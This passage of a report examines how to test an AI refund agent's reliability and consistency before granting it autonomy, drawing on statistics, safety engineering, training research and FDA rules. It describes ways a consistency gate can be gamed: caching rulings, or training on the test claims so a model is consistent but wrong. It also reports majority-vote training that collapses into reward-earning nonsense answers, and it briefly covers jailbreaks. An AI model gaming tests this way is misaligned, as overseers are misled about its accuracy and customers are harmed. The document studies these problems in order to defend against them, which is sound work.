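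The failure rate then sets a minimum for consistency. Disagreement can be at most twice the error rate, so an agent that gets at most 1% of its rulings wrong can disagree with itself on at most 2% of claims. Its outcome consistency on the Princeton scale must be at least (1 − 2*f*)², which is 0.96. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the minimum is 0.996. The highest score on GAIA was 0.84, and an agent with that score must fail at least 4% of the time.

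The airline could use 0.96 as a floor, as some financial services frameworks do with their own measures. But it would also have to measure the agent's failure rate directly, since an agent can be consistently wrong.

### How small failure rates compound

An agent may take ten steps to settle a simple claim and a hundred to settle a long dispute. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and any failed step spoils the result, the agent completes *n* steps correctly with probability *s*<sup>n</sup>. Pass^k uses the same formula, with attempts in place of steps.

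| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets only 37% of 100-step disputes right. To fail on at most 1% of those disputes, it can fail on only about 0.01% of steps.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so they do better than the formula predicts. Failures may also cluster in a few difficult claims, which leaves more claims free of errors than the formula predicts. The airline can avoid these assumptions by testing the agent on whole claims, provided the test includes disputes as long as the real ones.

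### The rule of three

If an agent fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 4.9%. If the airline sees 300 clean trials, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For *n* clean trials, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

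*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact numbers of trials. The last column below assumes a clerk needs five minutes to determine the correct ruling on each claim.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 25,000 hours |

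The last row corresponds to 99.999% reliability, the upper end of what critical infrastructure is expected to need, according to the Princeton letter. The trial counts in the table assume no failures. With one failure, the airline would need about 475 trials to support the 1% claim, and with two it would need about 630.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% had less than a one-in-20 chance of producing a clean record. It isn't the chance that an agent with a clean record is good enough. If nearly all the agents tested are bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

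A clean result can be strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the tester can claim a harm rate of at most 0.57%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would also produce no harmful output 59% of the time. Kaur also points out that a clean test on one mix of cases puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix, unless there is reason to think the two are alike.

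### Why repeated runs are not independent trials

A consistency test produces many runs from few cases, and repeat runs of one case add little information about how the agent handles others. An agent that handles a claim correctly once will probably do so again. If the airline runs its agent five times on each of 100 old claims and sees no failures, it would therefore be wrong to count 500 clean trials and claim a failure rate below 0.6%.

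The standard correction uses the within-case correlation ρ, which measures how strongly a failure in one run of a case goes with a failure in another. With *m* runs per case, *N* runs are worth

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. If ρ is 0.8, the 500 runs are worth 500/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 119. More runs of the same claims hardly help. With 50 runs per claim the total is worth 124 trials, and it can never exceed 100/0.8, or 125.

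Agents A and B from the earlier comparison are the extreme cases. Agent A always fails on the same tenth of claims, so its ρ is 1, and 500 runs on 100 claims give only as much information as 100 independent trials. Agent B fails at random, so its ρ is 0 and all 500 runs count as independent trials. For a given failure rate, the more consistently an agent fails on the same cases, the more different cases a tester needs to measure that rate.

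A correlation of 0.8 between repeated runs on the same item is realistic. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge ten times per item whether an answer matched a reference. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation for gpt-oss-20b under the standard prompt was 0.804, at which five runs on each of 100 items are worth about 119 independent trials. The correlation showed no clear relation to model size.

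At temperature zero, repeated runs can be nearly useless as extra trials. *GYROval* (2026), which tests cultural values in language models on 225 cases, warns that counting its repeated runs as independent would raise the sample to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Rewording a case or changing a detail doesn't make it a new trial either. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with an average of about 45 questions built from each rule. Scores on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to around 130 independent observations. When each rule was counted once, none of the four closest comparisons between top models was statistically significant. For such data, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which count a group of perfectly correlated questions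 as a single observation.

An airline with a budget of 500 runs can spread them in different ways. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and no failures.

| Design | Worth in independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 claims, one run each | 500 | 0.6% |
| 250 claims, two runs each | 278 | 1.1% |
| 100 claims, five runs each | 119 | 2.5% |
| 50 claims, ten runs each | 61 | 4.9% |

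The first design measures failures best but doesn't measure consistency. Two runs per claim are enough to estimate how often the agent disagrees with itself, so the second design is a sensible compromise. A decision gate that requires five matching rulings would need more runs on at least some claims.

The limits in the table are approximate because the correction comes from a variance formula, and Kaur warns that treating its result as a real number of trials is only a rough guide. A beta-binomial model, which gives each claim its own failure rate, is more principled. For 100 claims with five runs each, the model gives a limit of about 2.1% instead of 2.5%. Both are more than three times the 0.6% that the airline would get by counting every run.

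Published safety results often leave out the data needed for this correction. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

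### Limits from safety engineering

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long a tester would have to run software for a job such as flight control. The usual requirement was a failure probability between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10<sup>−9</sup> for ten hours, the average time to a failure is about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the tester would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure. One failure is too few to separate good systems from bad ones reliably. A test with acceptable error rates needs three, which takes 342 years.

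Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether engineers could combine several less reliable programs by having them vote. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> times an hour. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. If the true rate of joint failure were 10<sup>−7</sup> an hour, a tester would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one. Language models also make correlated errors, which cause the same problem.

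They concluded that engineers must either accept a much lower requirement or give up on proving it by experiment. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

An airline's refund desk is easier to test than a flight-control system, which processes ten or more inputs a second and has to get all of them right for hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that the test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years if a system receives one input a day and a tester can replay each in a tenth of a second. The airline can also replay old claims in parallel, and it needs a failure rate nearer 10<sup>−3</sup> than 10<sup>−9</sup>. The main limit on its testing is the number of different claims for which somebody has established the right ruling.

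In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

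To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that cars with a 20% lower death rate are safer, and have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

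Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is slightly short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, so even with no deaths, this record would not quite show with 95% confidence that its cars were as safe as human drivers in 2013. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Comparing rates of more common crashes takes far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

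Testers can therefore measure a large improvement in a common harm. But Waymo collected those miles by running the service, so it didn't have them when deciding whether to start. It based that decision on a safety case, a structured argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. For the same reason, Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and limited pilots. Pilots have to be large enough, though, because small ones that are nominally identical can give different results.

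Testers can also learn more from each trial by choosing it well. Kaur considers a search for failures that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, a single search that finds nothing is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure. The percentages are illustrative, and a tester has to measure the real ones. The airline could measure them by planting known faults in copies of its agent and counting how often its testers find them. It would also have to check how often they raise a false alarm about a good agent.

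### The two errors of a threshold

Any threshold will sometimes admit an unfit system and sometimes refuse a fit one. Engineers call the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, respectively. The rule of three controls only the consumer's risk. The next table shows how likely agents with different true failure rates are to pass if the airline wants to keep out those that fail at least 1% of the time.

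| Test | Fails 0.1% of claims | Fails 0.5% of claims | Fails 1% of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 claims, no failures allowed | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 630 claims, up to two failures allowed | 97% | 39% | 5% |

About a quarter of agents that are ten times better than they need to be fail the shorter test. Only 3% of them fail the longer one, which is just as strict with bad agents. For a test of fixed length, the airline can reject fewer good agents only by approving more bad ones, and vice versa.

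How to balance the two errors depends on how bad each one is. If admitting an unfit agent is *R* times as bad as refusing a fit one, Kaur shows that deployment is worthwhile only when the odds that the agent is unfit are at most 1 to *R*. In the earlier example, 120 of the 840 agents that passed a consistency gate were unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 6. Admitting every agent that passed would make sense only if admitting an unsafe agent were at most six times as bad as refusing a safe one.

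The same rule determines how long a test must be. If an agent is as likely to be unfit as fit and *R* is 100, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. When an unfit agent fails 1% of the time and a fit one fails half as often, that takes 915 clean trials. If *R* is 10, it takes 458. The length of the test depends much more on how rare failures are than on how bad they are. Making the worse error ten times as bad, which raises *R* from 10 to 100, only doubles the number of trials, but making failures ten times rarer multiplies it by ten, to about 9,200 for *R* = 100.

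The number of trials needed also depends on the starting odds. If other evidence had already put the odds of an unfit agent at 1 to 10, the airline could stop after 458 clean trials even with *R* at 100. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Nobody builds a car without many precautions, so test miles add to existing confidence, and what they prove depends heavily on how strong that confidence was. But the starting odds usually come from the developer, who wants to launch.

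Refusing autonomy to a system that is fit for it can also do serious harm. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), insisting on nearly flawless cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people would keep driving and crashing in the meantime. At the refund desk, a needless refusal mostly means paying clerks' wages and some waiting time. This supports a much stricter threshold, relative to human performance, for refunds than for cars.

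The two costs may also fall on different people. The airline pays for any clerks it keeps unnecessarily, but its customers lose money if it admits an agent that refuses valid claims. An airline that considers only its own costs will set *R* too low, which is a reason for a regulator or an independent reviewer to set it instead.

### People as the benchmark

One way to avoid choosing a number is to require that the agent be at least as consistent as the people it replaces, but that is not a high standard. Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that experienced radiologists who classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal contradict themselves 20% of the time when they see the same picture again. One reading in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 10% of all the readings are wrong.

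Fingerprint examiners did better when Ulery and colleagues retested 72 of them in 2012, about seven months after their first comparisons. They repeated roughly 90% of their decisions that two prints matched or didn't match. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and few were reversed. An agent can leave a claim undecided only if its designers let it pass the claim to a clerk.

Many models would already meet the radiologists' standard. All 13 in the earlier test on medical exam questions chose the same option in three runs at least 92% of the time. But exam questions are easier to answer consistently than X-rays are to read. The examiners also had seven months to forget a case and change their habits, while a tester can repeat an agent's run within a minute. A fairer comparison would retest the agent months later, after the updates it would receive in normal use.

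A stronger objection to using human consistency as the bar is that a single agent repeats its errors across every customer. Suppose the airline adds a clause that affects 2,000 claims a year, spread evenly over 20 clerks, and each clerk has a 10% chance of misreading it. On average 200 claims go wrong, and there is only about a 1% chance that more than 500 do. If one agent with the same 10% chance handles all the claims, the average is still 200, but there is a 90% chance that no claims go wrong and a 10% chance that all 2,000 do.

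An airline that could absorb 500 wrong rulings but not 2,000 should demand a lower chance of error from the agent than from a clerk. A customer who asks again may also get the right ruling from another clerk, but not from another run of the agent. The difference is smaller in practice, because clerks share manuals and training and may all misread the clause together. The agent's mistake is also easier to fix once somebody finds it, because one correction applies to every later ruling.

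The airline's choice of people for the comparison also matters. Waymo mainly compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, to measure the change from the status quo. It has also used a stricter model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. The human standard also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At the refund desk, the airline could choose, for example, the average clerk, the best clerk, or a clerk whose supervisor reviews large payments.

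Comparing error rates on the same claims would be fairer than comparing self-consistency, since a clerk who changes a wrong ruling to a right one is less consistent but does the customer no harm. The airline should also compare error rates separately for each kind of claim, because an average over all claims can hide a clause that the agent always misreads. With ten kinds of claim and a 1% limit for each, the airline would need about 300 trials per kind with no failures under the rule of three, or 3,000 in total.

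## How a passed test can be gamed or go out of date

If an airline requires an outcome consistency of 0.96, the agent's developer has a reason to raise the score, and some ways of doing so don't improve the agent's rulings. Even a score that hasn't been gamed describes the agent only as it was when it was tested.

### Removing the randomness

The easiest way to raise the consistency score is to stop the agent's answers from varying. A developer can lower the temperature, fix the random seed, use routines that always add numbers in the same order, or store the agent's first ruling on a claim and return it whenever the same text reappears.

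If agent B from the earlier comparison stored and reused its first ruling on each claim, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.64 to 1, but it would still get 10% of claims wrong because it would repeat its wrong rulings too. A majority vote, the airline's best way of improving B, would no longer help because every run would give the same ruling. B's errors would still be too scattered to route to a clerk.

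Customers gain very little from this. A wrongly refused customer who resends the same message is refused again, while another customer in the same position who words it differently may get paid, which is the inconsistency the gate was supposed to prevent.

Setting the temperature to zero may make the rulings somewhat better or worse, because it does more than fix the result of a random draw. The only way to tell which is to compare the rulings with the correct ones.

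Determinism is still useful for audits and debugging. If a customer disputes a refusal, the airline can replay the run and then change one detail, such as the cancellation date, to see whether that detail decided the case. A log can't show this because it records only what the agent did. When an engineer edits a deterministic agent's instructions, any changed ruling comes from the edit and not from chance.

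It also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates the model, and small numerical differences between the two can disrupt training. In a test by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through unless the engineers corrected for this mismatch. When both programs produced identical numbers, training ran smoothly without a correction. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

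This repeatability holds only if the hardware and software stay the same. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can significantly change a model's responses. An airline that wants to reproduce a ruling a year later has to keep the setup that produced it.

### Training a model to agree with itself

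A developer can also train a model directly for consistency. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times and is rewarded for every answer that matches the most common one. The method does not require correct answers, so it is attractive where they are expensive to obtain. It also optimises the consistency that a consistency gate measures.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers per maths problem. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on unseen problems as before. On two of three training sets, it matched a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement between the model's answers jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed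 by the same final answer to almost every problem. Accuracy also collapsed after longer training on one of the easier sets.

Majority-vote training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, so a model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of this training. The model correctly calculated that a chemistry problem called for 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a physics problem about a wheel. It earned the full reward both times, and it would also get a perfect score on a consistency test.

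When a model is rewarded for its own agreement or confidence, better training settings delay its collapse but don't seem to prevent it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues varied four settings across five such methods. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In their main majority-vote run, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement also rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training with correct answers, with no matching gain in accuracy.

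He et al. attribute both the early gains and the collapse to sharpening, in which training makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only reinforced the answer that was already most likely.

When two answers are nearly tied at the start, chance helps decide which one becomes permanent. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the runner-up wins. Let ζ be the initial gap between the model's scores for the two answers, η the size of a training step, and σ a constant for the noise in the votes. For small steps, the probability is approximately

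*P* = 1 − Φ(ζ / (σ√η))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a gap of 0 the probability is one half, and it shrinks as the gap grows or the steps get smaller. The formula assumes that each answer has its own separately adjustable score. In a real network, an update to one answer also moves the others, so Hwang and colleagues add a correction for this.

In one simulation of majority-vote training on a question with two close leading answers, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Hwang and colleagues also kept training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it. If a refund agent leans only slightly towards approving some kind of claim, this training could turn that nearly even split into a fixed rule.

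A model's average accuracy can hold steady or rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through training. Across three models, the models got worse at 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Most of the average gain came from the models more reliably solving problems they could already solve. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of the problems in one set while its average accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of that set, got worse at 0.8%.

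Small training sets create a different risk for a gate. He and colleagues found no collapse when they trained on 128 problems or fewer. In one run, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, the model settled on wrong answers to all 32, yet its accuracy on two other maths tests had improved. A developer who got hold of the airline's 100 test claims could train the agent on them in the same way, without knowing the correct rulings. The agent would then be highly consistent on those claims but wrong on many of them, and its results on other tests would show no sign of trouble.

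### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why majority-vote training often works even when many of the majorities are wrong. Each training step adds up the updates from many questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Updates from wrong majorities that have nothing in common therefore largely cancel out. On five models, the combined update pointed in the same direction as one based on correct answers, within measurement error.

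Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the correct labels. Randomly reversing up to 30% of them preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share according to a single rule destroyed it. An agent that misreads a clause also makes errors that follow a single rule. Every claim under that clause pushes training in the same direction, so majority-vote training would probably entrench the misreading.

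Researchers have proposed several remedies for the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the problems was enough for this set. They also had success with majority answers taken once from the original model, which stay fixed during training, and with training on only the easiest third of problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement across rephrased versions of a question.

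Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes, because these changes become rare as the model settles on a wrong answer. It reduces the reward while the majority is unstable, gives common minority answers a small reward, and skips some updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. For Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of problems on which the model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Work by He and colleagues instead based rewards on checking answers, for tasks where checking is easier than solving. In early tests, performance improved steadily without collapsing.

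### Training a model to ignore irrelevant wording

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt includes wording that shouldn't matter, such as a user's guess at the answer. The training target is the model's own response to the prompt without that wording.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied consistency training to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The model became less sycophantic, meaning less likely to adopt a user's wrong opinion, without losing accuracy on a general-knowledge exam. They also trained it against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a role-play or other text to get around a model's safety rules. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

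These results are probably better than those of majority-vote training because the targets were better. Irpan and colleagues used only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and they generated the refusals before training began. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites an experiment in which consistency training made test models that had been designed to be sycophantic even more so.

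Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four versions of this training to two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one, so the models had learned to discount hints without learning to tell which were correct. This may be acceptable at a refund desk, where a customer's opinion of what they are owed isn't evidence.

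The effect of a hint's position is a bigger problem for the airline. Gupta and colleagues placed every training hint before the question. When the hint also came first in the test, all four methods removed at least 80% of the errors that wrong hints had caused. When it came after the answer options, two methods removed only 14% to 28%. An agent could therefore pass a test in which customers say "I'm sure I'm owed the full fare" at the start, yet still give way when customers say it at the end.

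### How a score ages

A consistency score applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that was tested, and to the mix of claims used in the test. Any of these can change without the airline knowing.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model. In early March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to medium (Fortune, 2026). On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made the agent forgetful (quoted in Willison, 2026). The third change, a new instruction to keep responses short, also made the agent's code worse (Tessl, 2026).

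The changes reached different users at different times, so the reported symptoms varied widely, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20. Neither the model nor the interface developers use to call it directly had changed, so a company that retested only the model would have found nothing wrong, even while its agent was performing badly.

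The model behind a name can change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test that Kirgis and colleagues ran twice on ChatGPT-5, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two runs, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Providers can point an undated name at a newer version, and a name that includes a date is supposed to prevent this. But *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect measured in one dated version of GPT-4o averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs of the same test in June. The paper infers that the provider had updated the model silently.

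The June runs agreed with each other perfectly, while the May runs had varied. A self-consistency test would therefore have given a better score in June, even though the behaviour had changed completely. The airline has to compare new rulings with stored ones to notice such a change.

A single average may not reveal that a model's behavior has changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) followed a model with a fixed version name from June to August. One component of its bias halved while another stayed the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. The paper concludes that keeping a model's weights fixed does not guarantee that its behavior will stay the same.

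A consistency test completed in one afternoon misses drift that happens over days, so it overstates how consistent a system is. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots' ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, and for presidential actions the difference kept growing over 25 days. Some of the daily difference may come from question order, which also changed each day.

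The claims change as well. An agent tested on claims from a quiet spring may face thousands of storm cancellations in winter, or a type of fare that didn't exist at the time of the test, so its score would no longer reflect the work it does.

### Countermeasures

The airline can start by having an independent tester draw the test claims from a pool the developer has never seen and retire them after use, so the developer can't train on them or store rulings for them. Clerks have to establish the correct rulings for every new set. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider may still see the claims, because they pass through its servers. An agent can also pass by luck. One that fails 1% of claims has a 5% chance of passing the earlier test, which requires no failures in 300 claims, so in ten attempts it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The airline therefore has to limit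 the number of attempts or lengthen the test after each failed attempt.

The tester uses the agent's production settings, words each claim in several ways, and moves the customer's opinion around within the message. This exposes rulings memorized for one exact wording and training that works only when the opinion is in one position. To catch an agent that gives every claim the same ruling, the tester adds pairs of claims that differ in one decisive fact. If the policy allows free cancellation within 24 hours, one claim might involve a cancellation after 23 hours and the other after 25. The tester still has to compare the rulings with the correct ones, because an agent that misreads a clause can give the same wrong ruling however the claim is worded.

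After a pass, the airline records the model version, instructions, tools and settings, and retests when any of them changes. Some frameworks for software agents list the changes that cancel a result, and medical device rules let manufacturers agree on certain changes in advance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends retesting by category of risk. In its small trial, database and login functions stayed stable across model versions while results on tasks with structured data got worse. An overall score could have hidden this difference. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a security-related test the next day, with no announced change.

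A small daily check can catch some unannounced changes. Suppose the airline reruns the same 50 claims every day and an update alters 5% of rulings. The check has a 92% chance of showing at least one changed ruling. But if the agent's rulings normally differ between runs on 2% of claims, the check also has a 64% chance of showing a changed ruling on a day when nothing has happened. With deterministic inference and fixed inputs, an unchanged agent would never change a ruling, so a single difference would justify a full retest. Determinism is more useful for this than for raising the score, but it requires control over the servers or a provider that offers it.

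The score should also expire after a set period, because 50 fixed claims can't reflect new fares or a stormy winter. Suppose the airline handles 100,000 claims a year, retests every 90 days, and the mix of claims shifts at a random moment. On average, the agent handles about 12,000 claims between the shift and the next test. If the shift raises its failure rate from 1% to 3%, it makes about 250 extra errors. Testing every 30 days would cut this to about 80 but triple the number of tests, and at any interval, a shift the day after a test could go undetected until the next one.

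Once the agent works alone, clerks can check a random 100 of its rulings each week, and the airline can restore the approval step if they find four or more errors. An agent that still fails 1% of claims has a 1.8% chance of triggering this rule in any one week, and a 62% chance of triggering it at least once in a year. If its failure rate rises to 5%, the chance of triggering the rule in the first week is 74%. A lower error limit would catch bad agents sooner but interrupt good ones more often.

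The clerks have to sample refusals as well as payments, because some wrongly refused customers give up without complaining. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should count the errors, since that team has the most to lose if the agent is demoted. The airline also has to keep enough trained clerks to take the claims back, or it will be under pressure to leave a failing agent in charge.

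## How medical software rules treat repeatability and autonomy

The airline can set its own conditions for its refund agent, but a company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA was already reviewing repeatability tests, and at least one device that works without a doctor, before language models reached hospitals. It treats consistency as one part of the evidence about a device, and has no general consistency score that a device must reach before it can act alone.

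### What the FDA regulates

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intent mainly by what the maker says the product is for. A program that counts a jogger's heartbeats is normally outside the device rules, but the same program sold for detecting irregular heart rhythms is a medical device. Regulators call medical software "software as a medical device" when it isn't part of a machine such as a scanner.

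The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as bandages, mostly follow general rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices usually also have to meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices carry the highest risk, and each needs its own approval. Makers bring most Class II devices to market by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If a device of low or moderate risk has no predecessor, its maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a new device type and writes the requirements for it.

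The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, published a separate set of risk categories for software in 2014. The categories depend on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in the decision. Category IV is the highest.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
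|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses strokes would be in category IV, while software that only helps a doctor prioritise possible stroke patients would be in category III. The columns are therefore a rough scale of autonomy. As with the airline's stricter thresholds for larger refunds, more influence over a more serious decision calls for more scrutiny. Whether the software gives the same output twice doesn't affect its category.

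### Software whose reasoning a clinician can review

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the device rules. To qualify, the software must work with medical information without analysing images or signals, and it must make recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

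The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had previously treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Under the revised guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. To qualify, the software must still let a doctor review the basis for its advice, for example by showing which guideline and test results led to it.

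This condition protects patients from some errors that a consistency test would miss. A doctor who looks up a guideline can notice that a program has misread it, even if the program misreads it the same way every time. But a doctor who sees only one recommendation can't tell whether another run would have produced a different one. Two doctors could enter the same patient's details, receive opposite advice, and each find the stated reasons plausible. The exemption relies on the doctor to catch errors, and the review condition doesn't require the maker to measure how often the advice changes.

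An autonomous system doesn't qualify for this exemption because no professional reviews its output before it takes effect. A program that gives its recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify either.

### Repeatability in the 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025 as a draft for public comment, is the most detailed account of what the agency wants to know about AI devices. Such documents aren't binding, and "should" in them marks a recommendation. The draft takes its definition of validation from the device regulations of the time, under which a maker needed objective evidence that the requirements for a particular use "can be consistently fulfilled".

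A manufacturer measures repeatability and reproducibility in a precision study. For repeatability, the same operator tests the same patient several times with the same device. For reproducibility, the operators and devices vary.

Makers don't always have to run such a study. The draft recommends evaluating repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate", and says the results can help reviewers judge how uncertain a device's outputs are. Repeated tests may harm the patient if they involve radiation or an invasive procedure. They may also be impossible if the device tracks something that keeps changing, such as blood flow. Depending on the device, the maker can use simulated data or a phantom, an object that stands in for a patient's body.

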